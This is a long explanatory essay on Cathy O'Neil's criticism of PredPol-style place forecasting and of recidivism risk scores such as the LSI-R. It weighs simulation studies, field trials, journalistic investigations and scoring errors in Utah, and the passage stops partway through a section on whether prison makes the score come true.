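# Cathy O'Neil on predictive policing and recidivism risk scores

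## What did Cathy O'Neil object to in crime prediction and risk scoring?

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and data scientist who became one of the best-known critics of automated scoring with her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard and taught at Barnard College. According to Amstat News (2023), she moved into finance in 2007, just before the credit crisis, working first at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and then at a risk-analysis firm. In 2011 she became a data scientist in online advertising and joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of finance. In October 2016, soon after the book came out, she founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing), which checks algorithms for unfair or illegal effects.

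The book also covers teaching, lending, hiring and insurance, but two of its main targets are tools used in American criminal justice. The first is place forecasting, in which software uses past crime records to identify the small areas where crime is most likely next, so that commanders can send patrols there before police suspect anyone in particular. O'Neil's main example is PredPol, which its makers later renamed Geolitica. The second is the recidivism risk score, which rates how likely a person already in the system is to be rearrested or reconvicted within a set period. Officials may consult it when they set bail, pass sentence, consider parole or choose who gets treatment. Her main example is the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a 54-item questionnaire.

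It matters a good deal which of those decisions the score is used for. O'Neil reports that Rhode Island used the LSI-R only to pick prisoners for programmes against reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide sentences. She counted at least 24 states that used the LSI-R in some way. *Automated Justice* (Raher, 2017), a review of her book for the Prison Policy Initiative, cites a figure from the investigative newsroom ProPublica of nine states where scores figured in sentencing. Sentencing, the use she objects to most, is probably also the less common one.

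### The stop-and-frisk data

In 2011, at a weekend hackathon for volunteer data scientists, O'Neil led the team helping the New York Civil Liberties Union work on police data. The book says this was in spring, but mathbabe's *NYCLU* (2011), a post on her blog that apparently describes the same event, is dated 15 October. The team used the police department's records of "stop, question and frisk", a policy under which officers stopped and often searched people who looked suspicious to them. Stops had risen by 600 per cent over a decade, to nearly 700,000. About 85 per cent involved young black or Latino men, and one in a thousand had any link to a violent crime.

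Her reading of the numbers at the time was more cautious than the book's. Suppose, she wrote in mathbabe's *Datadive update* (2011), that black people make up 10 per cent of a community and 50 per cent of those whom police stop. Those figures would be less damning if black people also committed 50 per cent of the crimes. Judging the stops therefore requires a base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In her invented example, police stop black residents at nine times the rate of other residents, but black residents also commit nine times as many crimes per head, so the stops would be in proportion to the crimes. Her team looked for New York crime figures by area or ethnicity and could not find them.

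By December she had changed her mind about the policy, though not about the statistics. In mathbabe's *Is Stop, Question and Frisk racist?* (2011), she called the policy broadly racist, based on a young black New Yorker's account of his own stops, but granted that strict proof still required the crime data. She also proposed a thought experiment in which officers are sent to neighbourhoods at random, with the odds weighted by crime rate if necessary. She guessed that the policy would end the day a white hedge fund manager on the Upper East Side got the same treatment.

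Eight years later she doubted that the missing figures existed at all. "We don't really have crime data," she said in On the Media's *Biased Algorithms, Biased World*, a 2019 radio interview. Police have arrest data, and arrests depend on where officers go and what they let pass; plenty of white people smoke marijuana, she noted, without ever seeing a cell. Arrests are a proxy for crime, something measurable that stands in for something that isn't. If she is right, the comparison she wanted in 2011 would not have settled much, because the "50 per cent of crimes" would itself be partly a count of what the police had gone looking for. (This holds better for drug possession than for burglary or murder, which usually come to police notice whether or not an officer is standing there.)

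### Three tests for a harmful model

O'Neil uses the word "algorithm" broadly enough to include processes that don't need a computer. In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), her lead essay for an issue of Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, she defines an algorithm as a system trained on historical data and optimised to some definition of success. Her example is making family dinner. The data are the time she has and the ingredients in her kitchen, except ramen noodles, which she deliberately leaves out. Dinner succeeds if her children eat their vegetables. The children would define success differently and, over time, would end up with very different meals.

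Most algorithms in this sense do no harm. O'Neil calls one a weapon of math destruction, or WMD, if it meets three tests: opacity, scale and damage. The people it scores cannot see how it works, or even that it exists. It scores very large numbers of people, or easily could. And it works against the interests of many of them, even if others gain. She looks above all for damage caused by a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that later appear to confirm the model. For instance, an employer who turns away applicants with poor credit scores leaves them short of money, so they miss payments and their scores fall further. Her working rule, given in a December 2016 interview with the Los Angeles Times, was that a large, secret system had better be obviously harmless, and a large system that could do harm has to be transparent.

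Stop and frisk is a useful test case because O'Neil writes that it "isn't exactly a WMD". It relied on officers' judgment, and nobody had formalised it into an algorithm. Yet it had scale, a feedback loop and, on her account, damage. Police who stop enough people will find some drugs, some under-age drinkers and the occasional gun. Some of the people they stop get angry and are charged with resisting arrest. Every arrest then adds to the figures in the policy's favour. Stop and frisk was also fairly opaque. The records were public, but they were in a commercial statistics package's file format, and O'Neil could not convert them properly until a volunteer with the right software helped.

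So the policy arguably meets all three tests, but O'Neil excludes it because of a fourth condition that is not on her list. That is hard to reconcile with her own definition, which also counts the informal algorithms in people's heads. The case suggests that the harm she describes does not depend on software, and she seems to have come to say so herself. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, a 2026 podcast interview, she said that when she audits algorithms she is really auditing bureaucracies.

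The two tools she does condemn meet the opacity test least clearly. In a Harvard talk in October 2016, summarised in the Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she described both predictive policing and recidivism algorithms as secret. But PredPol's developers had published part of their method, and O'Neil's own book names the main inputs (the type, place and time of each crime) and mentions that the method draws on earthquake modelling. The secrecy that matters here is the police department's, because residents cannot learn from a published method how their own department has set up the software. Above all, they cannot learn whether it has included nuisance crimes, minor offences such as public drinking that often go unrecorded unless an officer sees them. O'Neil's objection to PredPol depends on that choice, which is why she calls the software a "do-it-yourself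 WMD".

The LSI-R is not really secret either, since agencies can buy the form and O'Neil quotes several of its questions. She objects that prison officials keep quiet about its purpose and that prisoners do not learn their scores. A few pages later she concedes that some prisoners can see their scores, though not how their answers produced them. She also describes recidivism models as intelligible only to a tiny elite, which is hard to reconcile with her telling SuperDataScience in 2026 that such tools are "simple as pie" and sometimes just a questionnaire and a sum of points.

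Both statements can be true if "opaque" means that people can't see how a score is calculated, rather than that the calculation is difficult. A prisoner may be unable to check simple arithmetic because he has no access to it. Giving him the form, the weights and the score would easily fix that, but most of her objections would remain, since publishing a question about a man's relatives does not make it fair. Her 2026 list of what makes an algorithm frightening partly addresses this. Besides secrecy, it includes two problems that a prisoner would still face after seeing how his score was calculated: nobody is accountable for mistakes, and the people affected cannot opt out.

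### From patrol to sentence

In O'Neil's account, uneven policing links the two tools. Patrols concentrate in poor neighbourhoods, where most residents are often black or Hispanic, and officers on a slow shift there arrest people for things that students regularly do unpunished. When one of these people is later sentenced for a crime, the risk assessment includes the earlier arrests, along with other effects of living in a heavily policed place. The LSI-R, for example, includes questions about the person's first involvement with the police and about friends and relatives with criminal records. O'Neil cites a New York Civil Liberties Union study in which black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the city's population but 40.6 per cent of the police stops. More than 90 per cent of the people stopped were innocent.

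A higher score then gives a judge a reason to impose a longer sentence. Years among other prisoners, followed by a job hunt with a criminal record, make the person more likely to commit another crime, and a new crime makes the score look right.

This is why she is unimpressed when people defend the scores as accurate. At Harvard she said that many recidivism algorithms are "actually pretty accurate", but attributed this to racist policing. If officers keep arresting the same kinds of people, past arrests will predict future arrests very well. She told On the Media that people with addictions or untreated mental illness are easy to predict and score high because the police repeatedly pick them up. Judges had told her that they did not want to send these people to prison.

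O'Neil supports each link separately and does not follow any defendant through all of them. Her best evidence is for the last link. The economist Michael Mueller-Smith studied 2.6 million court records from Harris County, Texas, and concluded that the longer people spent locked up, the more likely they were to commit further crimes. She supports the step from score to sentence much less well, because she does not show how much a high score changes the sentence a judge would otherwise have given. That step is missing in a state like Rhode Island, where scores were used only to direct prisoners into programmes.

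The chain also contains two loops that need different repairs. In the first, extra patrols change what the police record, but perhaps not how residents behave. Keeping nuisance crimes out of the forecasts, as O'Neil proposes, would weaken this loop. In the second, long sentences change the people who serve them. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, responding to O'Neil in Cato Unbound, argued that if prison makes people more likely to reoffend, the prison system is at fault and the remedy is shorter sentences across the board, however they are decided. That seems right about the second loop, but it doesn't address the problem with the police records in the first.

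### Neutral tools and "bias fatalism"

In the same issue, Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed O'Neil's broader claim that no algorithm is morally neutral. In Cato Unbound's *Fairy Dust, Pandora’s Box… or a Hammer* (2017), he asked what moral dilemma a checkers program or matrix multiplication could pose. He argued that algorithms, like hammers, are neutral in the abstract, and that any moral weight comes from what people do with them. In his view, a wrongful imprisonment is equally tragic whether a biased human or a biased algorithm is behind it. He concluded that the law should focus on particular uses and be strictest where a government can take away someone's liberty.

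Watney is right about checkers, but O'Neil's own examples are different. She describes a group in California that wanted an algorithm to help decide which reports of a child in danger warranted a caseworker's visit. A false positive here is a family suspected when there is no serious abuse, and a false negative is an abused child whose case nobody investigates. Someone has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other, and no amount of data can settle that. In court, a false positive is a person labeled high-risk who would not have reoffended, and a false negative is a person labeled low-risk who reoffends.

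Watney could reply that an agency makes this choice when it uses the score and picks the cut-off for "high risk", which is where he thinks the ethics belong. That is a fair reply about the cut-off, but whoever builds the score chooses the data and the target earlier. A score trained on rearrests forecasts police behaviour as well as offending, however carefully an agency later uses it.

He also feared that O'Neil's readers would become activists against algorithms as such, or sink into what he called "bias fatalism", the belief that bias is inevitable, so there is no point in trying. He pointed out that human judges do badly too and that software can make reform possible. New Jersey had just replaced its old bail system with one built on a risk assessment, and its jail population fell by 20 per cent in six months. The state changed its bail rules at the same time, so the figure does not show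 how much the scores contributed. The journalist Laura Hudson, also writing in the issue, wanted evidence that algorithms led to fairer outcomes before anyone handed such decisions over to them.

The charge of fatalism fits O'Neil's essay poorly. She writes that algorithms are neither society's only problem nor its biggest, and much of the essay is about how to fix them. She argues that the public should settle the moral trade-offs and that data scientists should translate those decisions into code, then track the errors and who bears them. Because any firm that does this alone will lose money, she wants laws that bind every firm. Eight months earlier, she had told the Los Angeles Times that an audit might find an algorithm racist but still better than the status quo, and that the justice system with risk scores should be compared with the system without them.

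The book is harder to defend. In it, O'Neil writes that it is unreasonable to give any weight to the LSI-R's questions about family, friends and neighbourhood, and in 2026 she still thought it unconstitutional to sentence people by recidivism scores. On that view, no audit result could justify using the scores in sentencing. She wants most algorithms measured and fixed, but she wants this use stopped. She and Watney barely differ on openness, though. He would require open-source code for every algorithm that can take away someone's civil rights. She told her Harvard audience that a score which changes sentences is "tantamount to a law on the books", and that people have a right to understand their laws.

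## Does predictive policing feed on the data it creates?

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe how PredPol turns the type, place and time of past crimes into a patrol map. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres on a side and estimates a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate, which depends on how much crime police recorded there over the past 365 days. The second term adds a temporary increase for each of those crimes. Here tᵢ is the time of the crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that each one sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Seismologists use this kind of equation for aftershocks, and it also suits burglary because burglars tend to return to the same area. In the Los Angeles trials, the software recalculated the scores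 early every morning and marked the 20 highest-scoring boxes on a map. Officers could choose what to do once they got there.

O'Neil's case study is Reading, a poor city in Pennsylvania that had cut 45 police officers. In *Justice in the age of big data* (2017), an extract from her book published by TED, she recounts that the city's police chief bought PredPol in 2013 and announced a year later that burglaries were down by 23 per cent. That figure alone is weak evidence that the software worked. Burglary might have fallen anyway, especially if the chief bought the software after a bad year, and the department may have changed other things at the same time. Judging the software's effect would require a comparison with similar towns that didn't use it.

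Predictive policing shows weaker results in more rigorous comparisons. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* contrasts before-and-after claims like Reading's with a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana. The research organisation RAND ran that trial and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

### The argument about nuisance crime

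O'Neil's criticism applies even if the software works. She accepts that a community probably benefits if officers spend more time in high-risk areas and stop burglars and car thieves, and she gives PredPol credit for targeting places instead of individuals. She objects to including nuisance crimes in the data, which is optional. American police call serious offences Part 1 crimes, and a department can enter those alone or add Part 2 crimes, such as vagrancy, aggressive panhandling and small drug sales.

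Officers record more Part 2 crimes where they patrol more, so adding these records to a predictive model sends patrols back to the same places. Officers who went there to stop burglaries also stop teenagers drinking from a bottle in a paper bag, and each stop can add another crime to the map. American cities are segregated enough that location is a good proxy for race. A model with no data on race can therefore still concentrate arrests on black and Hispanic residents.

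O'Neil grants that nuisance data, such as records of antisocial behaviour, might help to predict serious crime, but she still thinks it should be left out. Leaving it out would not address her other complaint, that police pursue the poor and largely ignore financial fraud, because a map of burglaries doesn't show fraud either.

### Two districts and an urn

In an invented example of the loop, two districts have the same amount of crime, but police happen to start with 11 records from the first and 10 from the second. Every day the only patrol goes to the district with more records and logs three nuisance offences there. In a second version, residents of each district also report five burglaries a day. In a third, the department follows O'Neil's advice and keeps only the residents' reports.

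| Records used, after 30 days | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol's finds only | 101 | 10 | 91% |
| Patrol's finds and residents' reports | 251 | 160 | 61% |
| Residents' reports only | 161 | 160 | 50% |

In the first version, the police learn nothing about the second district because they never go there. Residents' reports make the shares more accurate, and O'Neil's remedy makes them almost exactly right. But the first district still leads by 161 to 160, so the patrol goes there every day and finds its three nuisance offences. Discarding the data keeps those arrests from steering the next patrol, but the arrests still happen and still go on the criminal records that courts later read.

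The example is extreme because the leading district gets every patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a milder rule, under which each district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. A ball is drawn at random, and the officer goes to the district of that colour. The ball is then put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

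When the two districts have equal crime, the share of patrols each receives settles at a level that depends on luck and on the starting numbers of balls in the urn. (The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are those starting numbers.) With 11 and 10 balls, the first district would probably end up with between 30 and 75 per cent of the patrols, and further patrolling would not correct the error. When the crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues show this happening when an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other.

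That long run can be extremely long. If the two districts start with equal records, and leaving chance aside, the second district's records would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before it received 90 per cent of the patrols. Patrols concentrate much faster in a system that discards old data, as PredPol does. In a simulation based on Oakland drug figures, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of being removed after every round. Within 1,000 days, the district with more crime was getting all the patrols, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the two districts' crime.

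Ensign and colleagues stress that residents' reports weaken this effect without removing it. But the remainder can be small. If patrol finds and residents' reports count equally in their formula, the 10 per cent district settles at 46.4 per cent of the patrols, when its fair share is 47.6 per cent. (This assumes that residents report crime equally well in both places.)

Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the offences that officers discover themselves, in proportion to how often they patrol each district. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in one of two districts, the system drops 90 per cent of the offences they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way in simulation, its forecasts fluctuated a lot around the correct ratio. This method keeps some of the data that O'Neil would throw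 out, but the department has to know which records came from its own officers. The researchers warn that it may fail where reported and discovered offences do not reflect actual crime.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Bogotá

The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much of the data comes from crimes that officers discover themselves. For crime in general, that share seems to be small. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80 per cent of reports to victims or witnesses and 6 per cent to police on the scene. Drug offences are different because they seldom have a victim who calls the police.

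In the best-known test of the argument, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime and noted which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. They estimated where drug use happened by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

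Lum and Isaac then added 20 per cent to the recorded crimes in every square that received a patrol and fed the results back in. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it had already picked. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, the simulation shows that the loop can occur with PredPol's method but does not measure how strong it is.

PredPol replied that it used neither drug offences nor arrest data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data included reports that had led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac had picked drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check on the police figures. That is a good reason, but choosing drug crime also makes Oakland close to the worst case for this kind of feedback.

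The main evidence from real patrols comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned either the software's map or one drawn by a crime analyst, without knowing that there were two kinds. The forecasts covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The areas marked by the software contained 4.2 per cent of these crimes, and those marked by the analysts contained 2.2 per cent. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the software's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps. Two of the researchers later acknowledged that these two reductions were measured too imprecisely to show that the software prevented more crime. According to the R Street Institute, several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

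The software repeated its predictions far more than the analysts did. In one division, 62 per cent of its boxes were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of the analysts' boxes. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would accurate predictions in places where burglary is a lasting problem.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) re-examined the trial to see whether the software had changed who got arrested. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.) They found no statistically significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between software days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

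This is reassuring only in that the software did not make the racial mix worse than the analysts' maps did, and those maps may have been just as skewed. The trial also could not have detected O'Neil's loop. It left out nuisance crimes, and because software days and analyst days took place in the same divisions, anything officers recorded on a software day was also in the files that the analysts consulted afterwards. A bias that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to discretionary crimes or arrests.

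Forecasts built only on victims' reports can still be skewed by differences in how often victims report crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents of the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. They trained a PredPol-style model on the reported crimes alone. Some predicted hot spots moved from districts with a lot of crime but low reporting rates to districts with less crime but higher reporting rates.

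Patrols do not directly create these reports, so uneven reporting is not the loop O'Neil describes, but it can still distort the map even with her remedy. One American study that Akpinar and colleagues review found that assaults were reported most often when victim and offender were both black. If that held across a city, the map would exaggerate crime in black areas. In other places, low trust in the police could hide crime in those areas.

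### What police departments fed in

O'Neil's argument depends on departments having included the kinds of offences she describes in their predictions. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million of the PredPol forecasts that journalists had found on an unsecured server. These forecasts were sent to 38 American agencies between 2018 and 2021. Four of the agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. Piscataway alone received nearly 9,600 drug predictions.

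The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it told new customers to leave out offences that lack a clear victim and depend on officers' discretion. He said adding such offences later was up to the customers. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such instruction.

Only about one agency in ten followed the practice O'Neil warned about, at least for drugs. Other records that depend on police activity may have entered the data less visibly. The automatic feeds mixed incidents reported by the public with incidents reported by officers, and Piscataway also forecast drink-driving and traffic offences. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that arrests at one housing complex, a few of them for trespassing, had gone into the algorithm along with emergency calls. The software was predicting burglaries, robberies and other serious crimes there, so it is unclear how much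 a trespassing arrest could have changed the forecast.

The racial pattern was much more widespread than the drug forecasts. The Markup (2021) reports in its account of its methods that in at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Piscataway and Boone County, two of the four places that forecast drug crime, were among ten exceptions to the general pattern by race and income. Many of Piscataway's traffic predictions fell on main roads near richer, whiter areas. If nuisance data were the main cause of the disparity, places that forecast drug crime would be less likely to be exceptions.

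The journalist Jesse Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, offered a simpler explanation, that the targeted neighbourhoods have more crime. The Markup had pointed out that white victims are less likely to go to the police. Singal compared that gap with the gap in victimisation. White victims left 54 per cent of violent crimes unreported and black victims 46 per cent, but black Americans were more than twice as likely to suffer a completed violent crime and over five times as likely to be murdered. He also cited a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81 per cent of black respondents wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did.

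Singal is right that unequal predictions do not prove bias, and the reporting gap he cites is far too small to explain a large difference in violent crime. But his figures do not help with drug forecasts, where the question is whether patrols produced the records that seemed to justify them. In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders acknowledged that forecasting by place could create a feedback loop, and they estimated that in Indianapolis their algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly between the groups but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said that doing so would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. O'Neil had described the same trade-off and favoured giving up some accuracy for more even treatment.

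Singal also complained that the reporters had never checked whether the forecasts were accurate. They did so two years later for Plainfield, New Jersey, the only city to supply enough data on where its officers had been. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the test had to exclude boxes where police had visited and no crime was reported, because the visit may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

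That success rate, under half of 1 per cent, is less bad than it sounds because Plainfield got about 80 predictions a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. Even perfect predictions would have left most boxes empty. In the Los Angeles trial, by a rough count, a little under 1 per cent of the software's boxes caught a crime, about twice the rate for the analysts' boxes. Plainfield's predictions did badly, but no worse than those of the Los Angeles analysts, who had more crime to find.

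Plainfield's records cast more doubt on whether the loop was running at all, because forecasts can't change what officers record if officers ignore them. Officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations. Across the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. This evidence is weak, however, because most agencies refused to hand over data.

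### The end of PredPol

Los Angeles, PredPol's original partner, dropped the software in 2020. The police department cited its budget, but its inspector general had been unable to tell whether the tool worked, and local campaigners had been protesting against it. That June, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ordinance still lets the city council approve a tool by resolution if the council finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology, that the tool safeguards civil rights and that it will not perpetuate bias.

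O'Neil told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that year that the software was "propagating racism". This was much blunter than her book, which called PredPol useful and even high-minded. The phrase fairly describes what the Oakland simulation predicts for drug enforcement, but nobody has shown that burglary forecasts based on victims' calls have the same effect.

By late 2021 only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology firm, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol platform. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, since 2018.

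Researchers still lack a record of crime that is independent of the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore by treating the city's recorded crimes as all its crimes and assuming that every neighbourhood is equally likely to report them. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions are unrealistic and suggests that the bias could even change direction over longer runs. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, so that the records can be checked before anyone forecasts from them. An unusual profile can show an auditor which areas to investigate, but not how much crime is missing from the records or why.

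## Is it fair to sentence someone by a score such as the LSI-R?

In court, a risk score may again count the arrests that patrols produce. O'Neil's main example of such a score, the LSI-R, has 54 items in ten domains, from criminal history to friends and money. In *Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, its publisher, MHS, describes it as a guide to how closely officials should supervise someone and what treatment to offer, but doesn't mention sentencing.

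### How the score adds up

O'Neil gets some of the LSI-R's mechanics wrong. She writes that prisoners fill out the questionnaire, that statisticians gave more points to the answers that best predict reoffending, and that outsiders don't know the exact weights. In practice, a trained assessor completes the form after interviewing the person for 30 to 45 minutes. Prince and Butters (2013), in *Recidivism Risk Prediction and Prevention Assessment in Utah*, explain that most items are yes-or-no questions and that some use a scale from 0 to 3. Each answer becomes a 1 if it is unfavourable and a 0 if it isn't, and the score is the number of 1s.

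Some facts still count for more than others, because they trigger several items. The form has separate items for having at least one, at least two and at least three previous convictions, so a person with three gets three points. Someone out of work gets four points, one for being unemployed and three more because the rules treat unemployed people as having problems with their performance at work, their colleagues and their bosses.

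Suppose two men have committed the same crime and have the same criminal record, and the first scores 15. The only differences are that the second is unemployed, is short of money, lives in a high-crime neighbourhood, and has a brother and a friend with criminal records. He gets four more points for unemployment, one each for money, neighbourhood and brother, and two for the friend, who also counts as a criminal acquaintance. His total is 24, which was the start of the high-risk band in Utah but is a moderate risk under the publisher's own bands.

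O'Neil is therefore wrong about the weights, but knowing them doesn't answer her main argument, because she thinks a brother's criminal record should carry no weight.

### Should family and friends count?

O'Neil compares the score to evidence at a trial. If a prosecutor brought up the criminal record of a defendant's brother or the crime rate in the defendant's neighbourhood, the defence would object and a serious judge would sustain the objection. "We are judged by what we do, not by who we are," she writes, and she argues that a score based partly on a person's relatives and neighbours breaks that rule.

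The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a sentencing hearing has looser rules than a trial. In Williams v. New York (1949), the US Supreme Court let judges consider a convicted person's background when they choose a sentence, even if the information would be inadmissible at trial. Courts can also weigh personal details without a risk score. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a legal chapter critical of such scores, notes that Wisconsin tells the officials who write presentence reports to consider a person's intelligence, hygiene, use of public benefits and peer group.

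Defence lawyers often describe a client's deprived childhood in the hope of a lighter sentence, since it may make the client less to blame. But the same childhood can raise a risk score, which a judge may see as a reason for a heavier sentence.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* also offers a firmer basis for O'Neil's view, arguing that when the state burdens some people for the safety of others, it should give them a fair chance to avoid the burden by choosing differently. Nobody chooses a father's criminal record, and few people choose their friends knowing that a court may hold the choice against them. On this argument, a forecast of someone's behaviour may inform a sentence only if it is accurate, spreads its errors evenly and relies solely on what the person has done, and the LSI-R fails the last condition.

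This standard has a drawback by O'Neil's own reasoning. Without the questions about family, friends and neighbourhood, the score would depend more heavily on criminal history, which she says partly reflects where the police patrol.

Her objection is much weaker when officials use the score only for treatment, as in her Rhode Island example. Questions about work, drink and friends then help to show what support a prisoner needs. But a score collected for one purpose can easily be used for another. Utah included the same score in presentence reports for judges, and used it to set the level of supervision on probation and parole and to help decide who could get money for drug treatment.

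### Accuracy and race

Defenders of the scores reply that judges have to estimate risk anyway and do it badly. Prince and Butters cite a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that statistical methods beat experts' judgement in 19 of 20 studies.

Olver, Stockdale and Wormith (2013), in *Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales*, pooled 128 studies of the LSI-R and its sister tools, covering 137,931 people. (Wormith earns royalties from one of the sister tools.) They measured accuracy by the correlation between the score and later reoffending, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.38 in Canada, where the tools were developed, but only 0.20 in the United States. If half of a group reoffends, a correlation of 0.20 means that roughly 60 per cent of the higher-scoring half reoffend, against 40 per cent of the lower-scoring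 half. Predicting that the higher-scoring half will reoffend and the lower-scoring half won't would therefore be wrong for about 40 per cent of people, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The table shows how many LSI-R items Prince and Butters list in each domain, next to the average correlations that Olver and colleagues found across all versions of the tool.

| Domain | Items | Correlation with reoffending |
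|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 10 | 0.28 |
| Education and employment | 10 | 0.24 |
| Alcohol and drugs | 9 | 0.20 |
| Companions | 5 | 0.22 |
| Emotional and personal | 5 | 0.14 |
| Family and marital | 4 | 0.14 |
| Attitudes | 4 | 0.19 |
| Accommodation | 3 | 0.14 |
| Financial | 2 | 0.12 |
| Leisure | 2 | 0.16 |

Family and accommodation, which includes neighbourhood, are among the weakest predictors, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The designers have already dropped the separate sections on money and accommodation from the LSI-R's successor, the LS/CMI, although they kept some of those questions elsewhere in it. Questions about friends are harder to remove, because companions predict reoffending better than drink and drugs do.

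The average correlation was similar for ethnic minorities (0.27) and everyone else (0.29), but the result for black people is less certain. One study, with about 6,500 of the 10,300 black participants, found only a small effect. When studies are weighted by size, the correlation for black people is 0.18 with that study and 0.33 without it. Olver and colleagues treated the study as an outlier, but it included most of the black participants.

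Some American studies have also found the LSI-R less accurate for particular racial groups. *The Predictive Validity of the LSI-R*, a brief from the Nebraska Center for Justice Research, found that the score was much less accurate for Native American women in North Dakota than for other women there. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Predictive Validity*, a study of men in one Midwestern state's prisons, found that the LSI-R was better at predicting how often white inmates would break prison rules than how often other inmates would. Even equal correlations between scores and outcomes wouldn't show that mistakes fall equally on each group, and whether they do became the central question in the dispute over COMPAS.

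### Wrong totals in Utah

Accuracy studies are of little use to a defendant whose score was miscalculated. Prince and Butters set out to test how well the LSI-R predicted reoffending in Utah, but the state's data were too unreliable. Of 97,641 assessments between 2000 and 2013, 23.7 per cent had a total that didn't match the answers. In 2009 the figure was 45.6 per cent. The software's errors usually made scores too high. It put 8.5 per cent of assessments, roughly 8,300, in too high a risk band and 0.1 per cent in too low a band. Nobody could explain the fault, and new software seems to have fixed it by accident in 2013.

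Assessors also made mistakes in the other direction. In 41.6 per cent of assessments, they marked someone as unemployed but didn't add all three of the extra points. Two unemployed people with identical histories could therefore get scores three points apart depending on who interviewed them. In 13.7 per cent of assessments, probably including some of the same ones, so many answers were missing that the publisher would have treated the result as invalid.

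Utah's experience supports openness better than anything O'Neil says about hidden weights. A defendant with the completed form could have found a wrong total by counting, but the corrections department missed the problem for 13 years.

### Does prison make the score come true?

O'Neil's second argument is that a high score brings a defendant a longer sentence, and prison then leads to more crime. When the defendant reoffends, she writes, the model "can claim another success". This argument applies even if the score is added up correctly.

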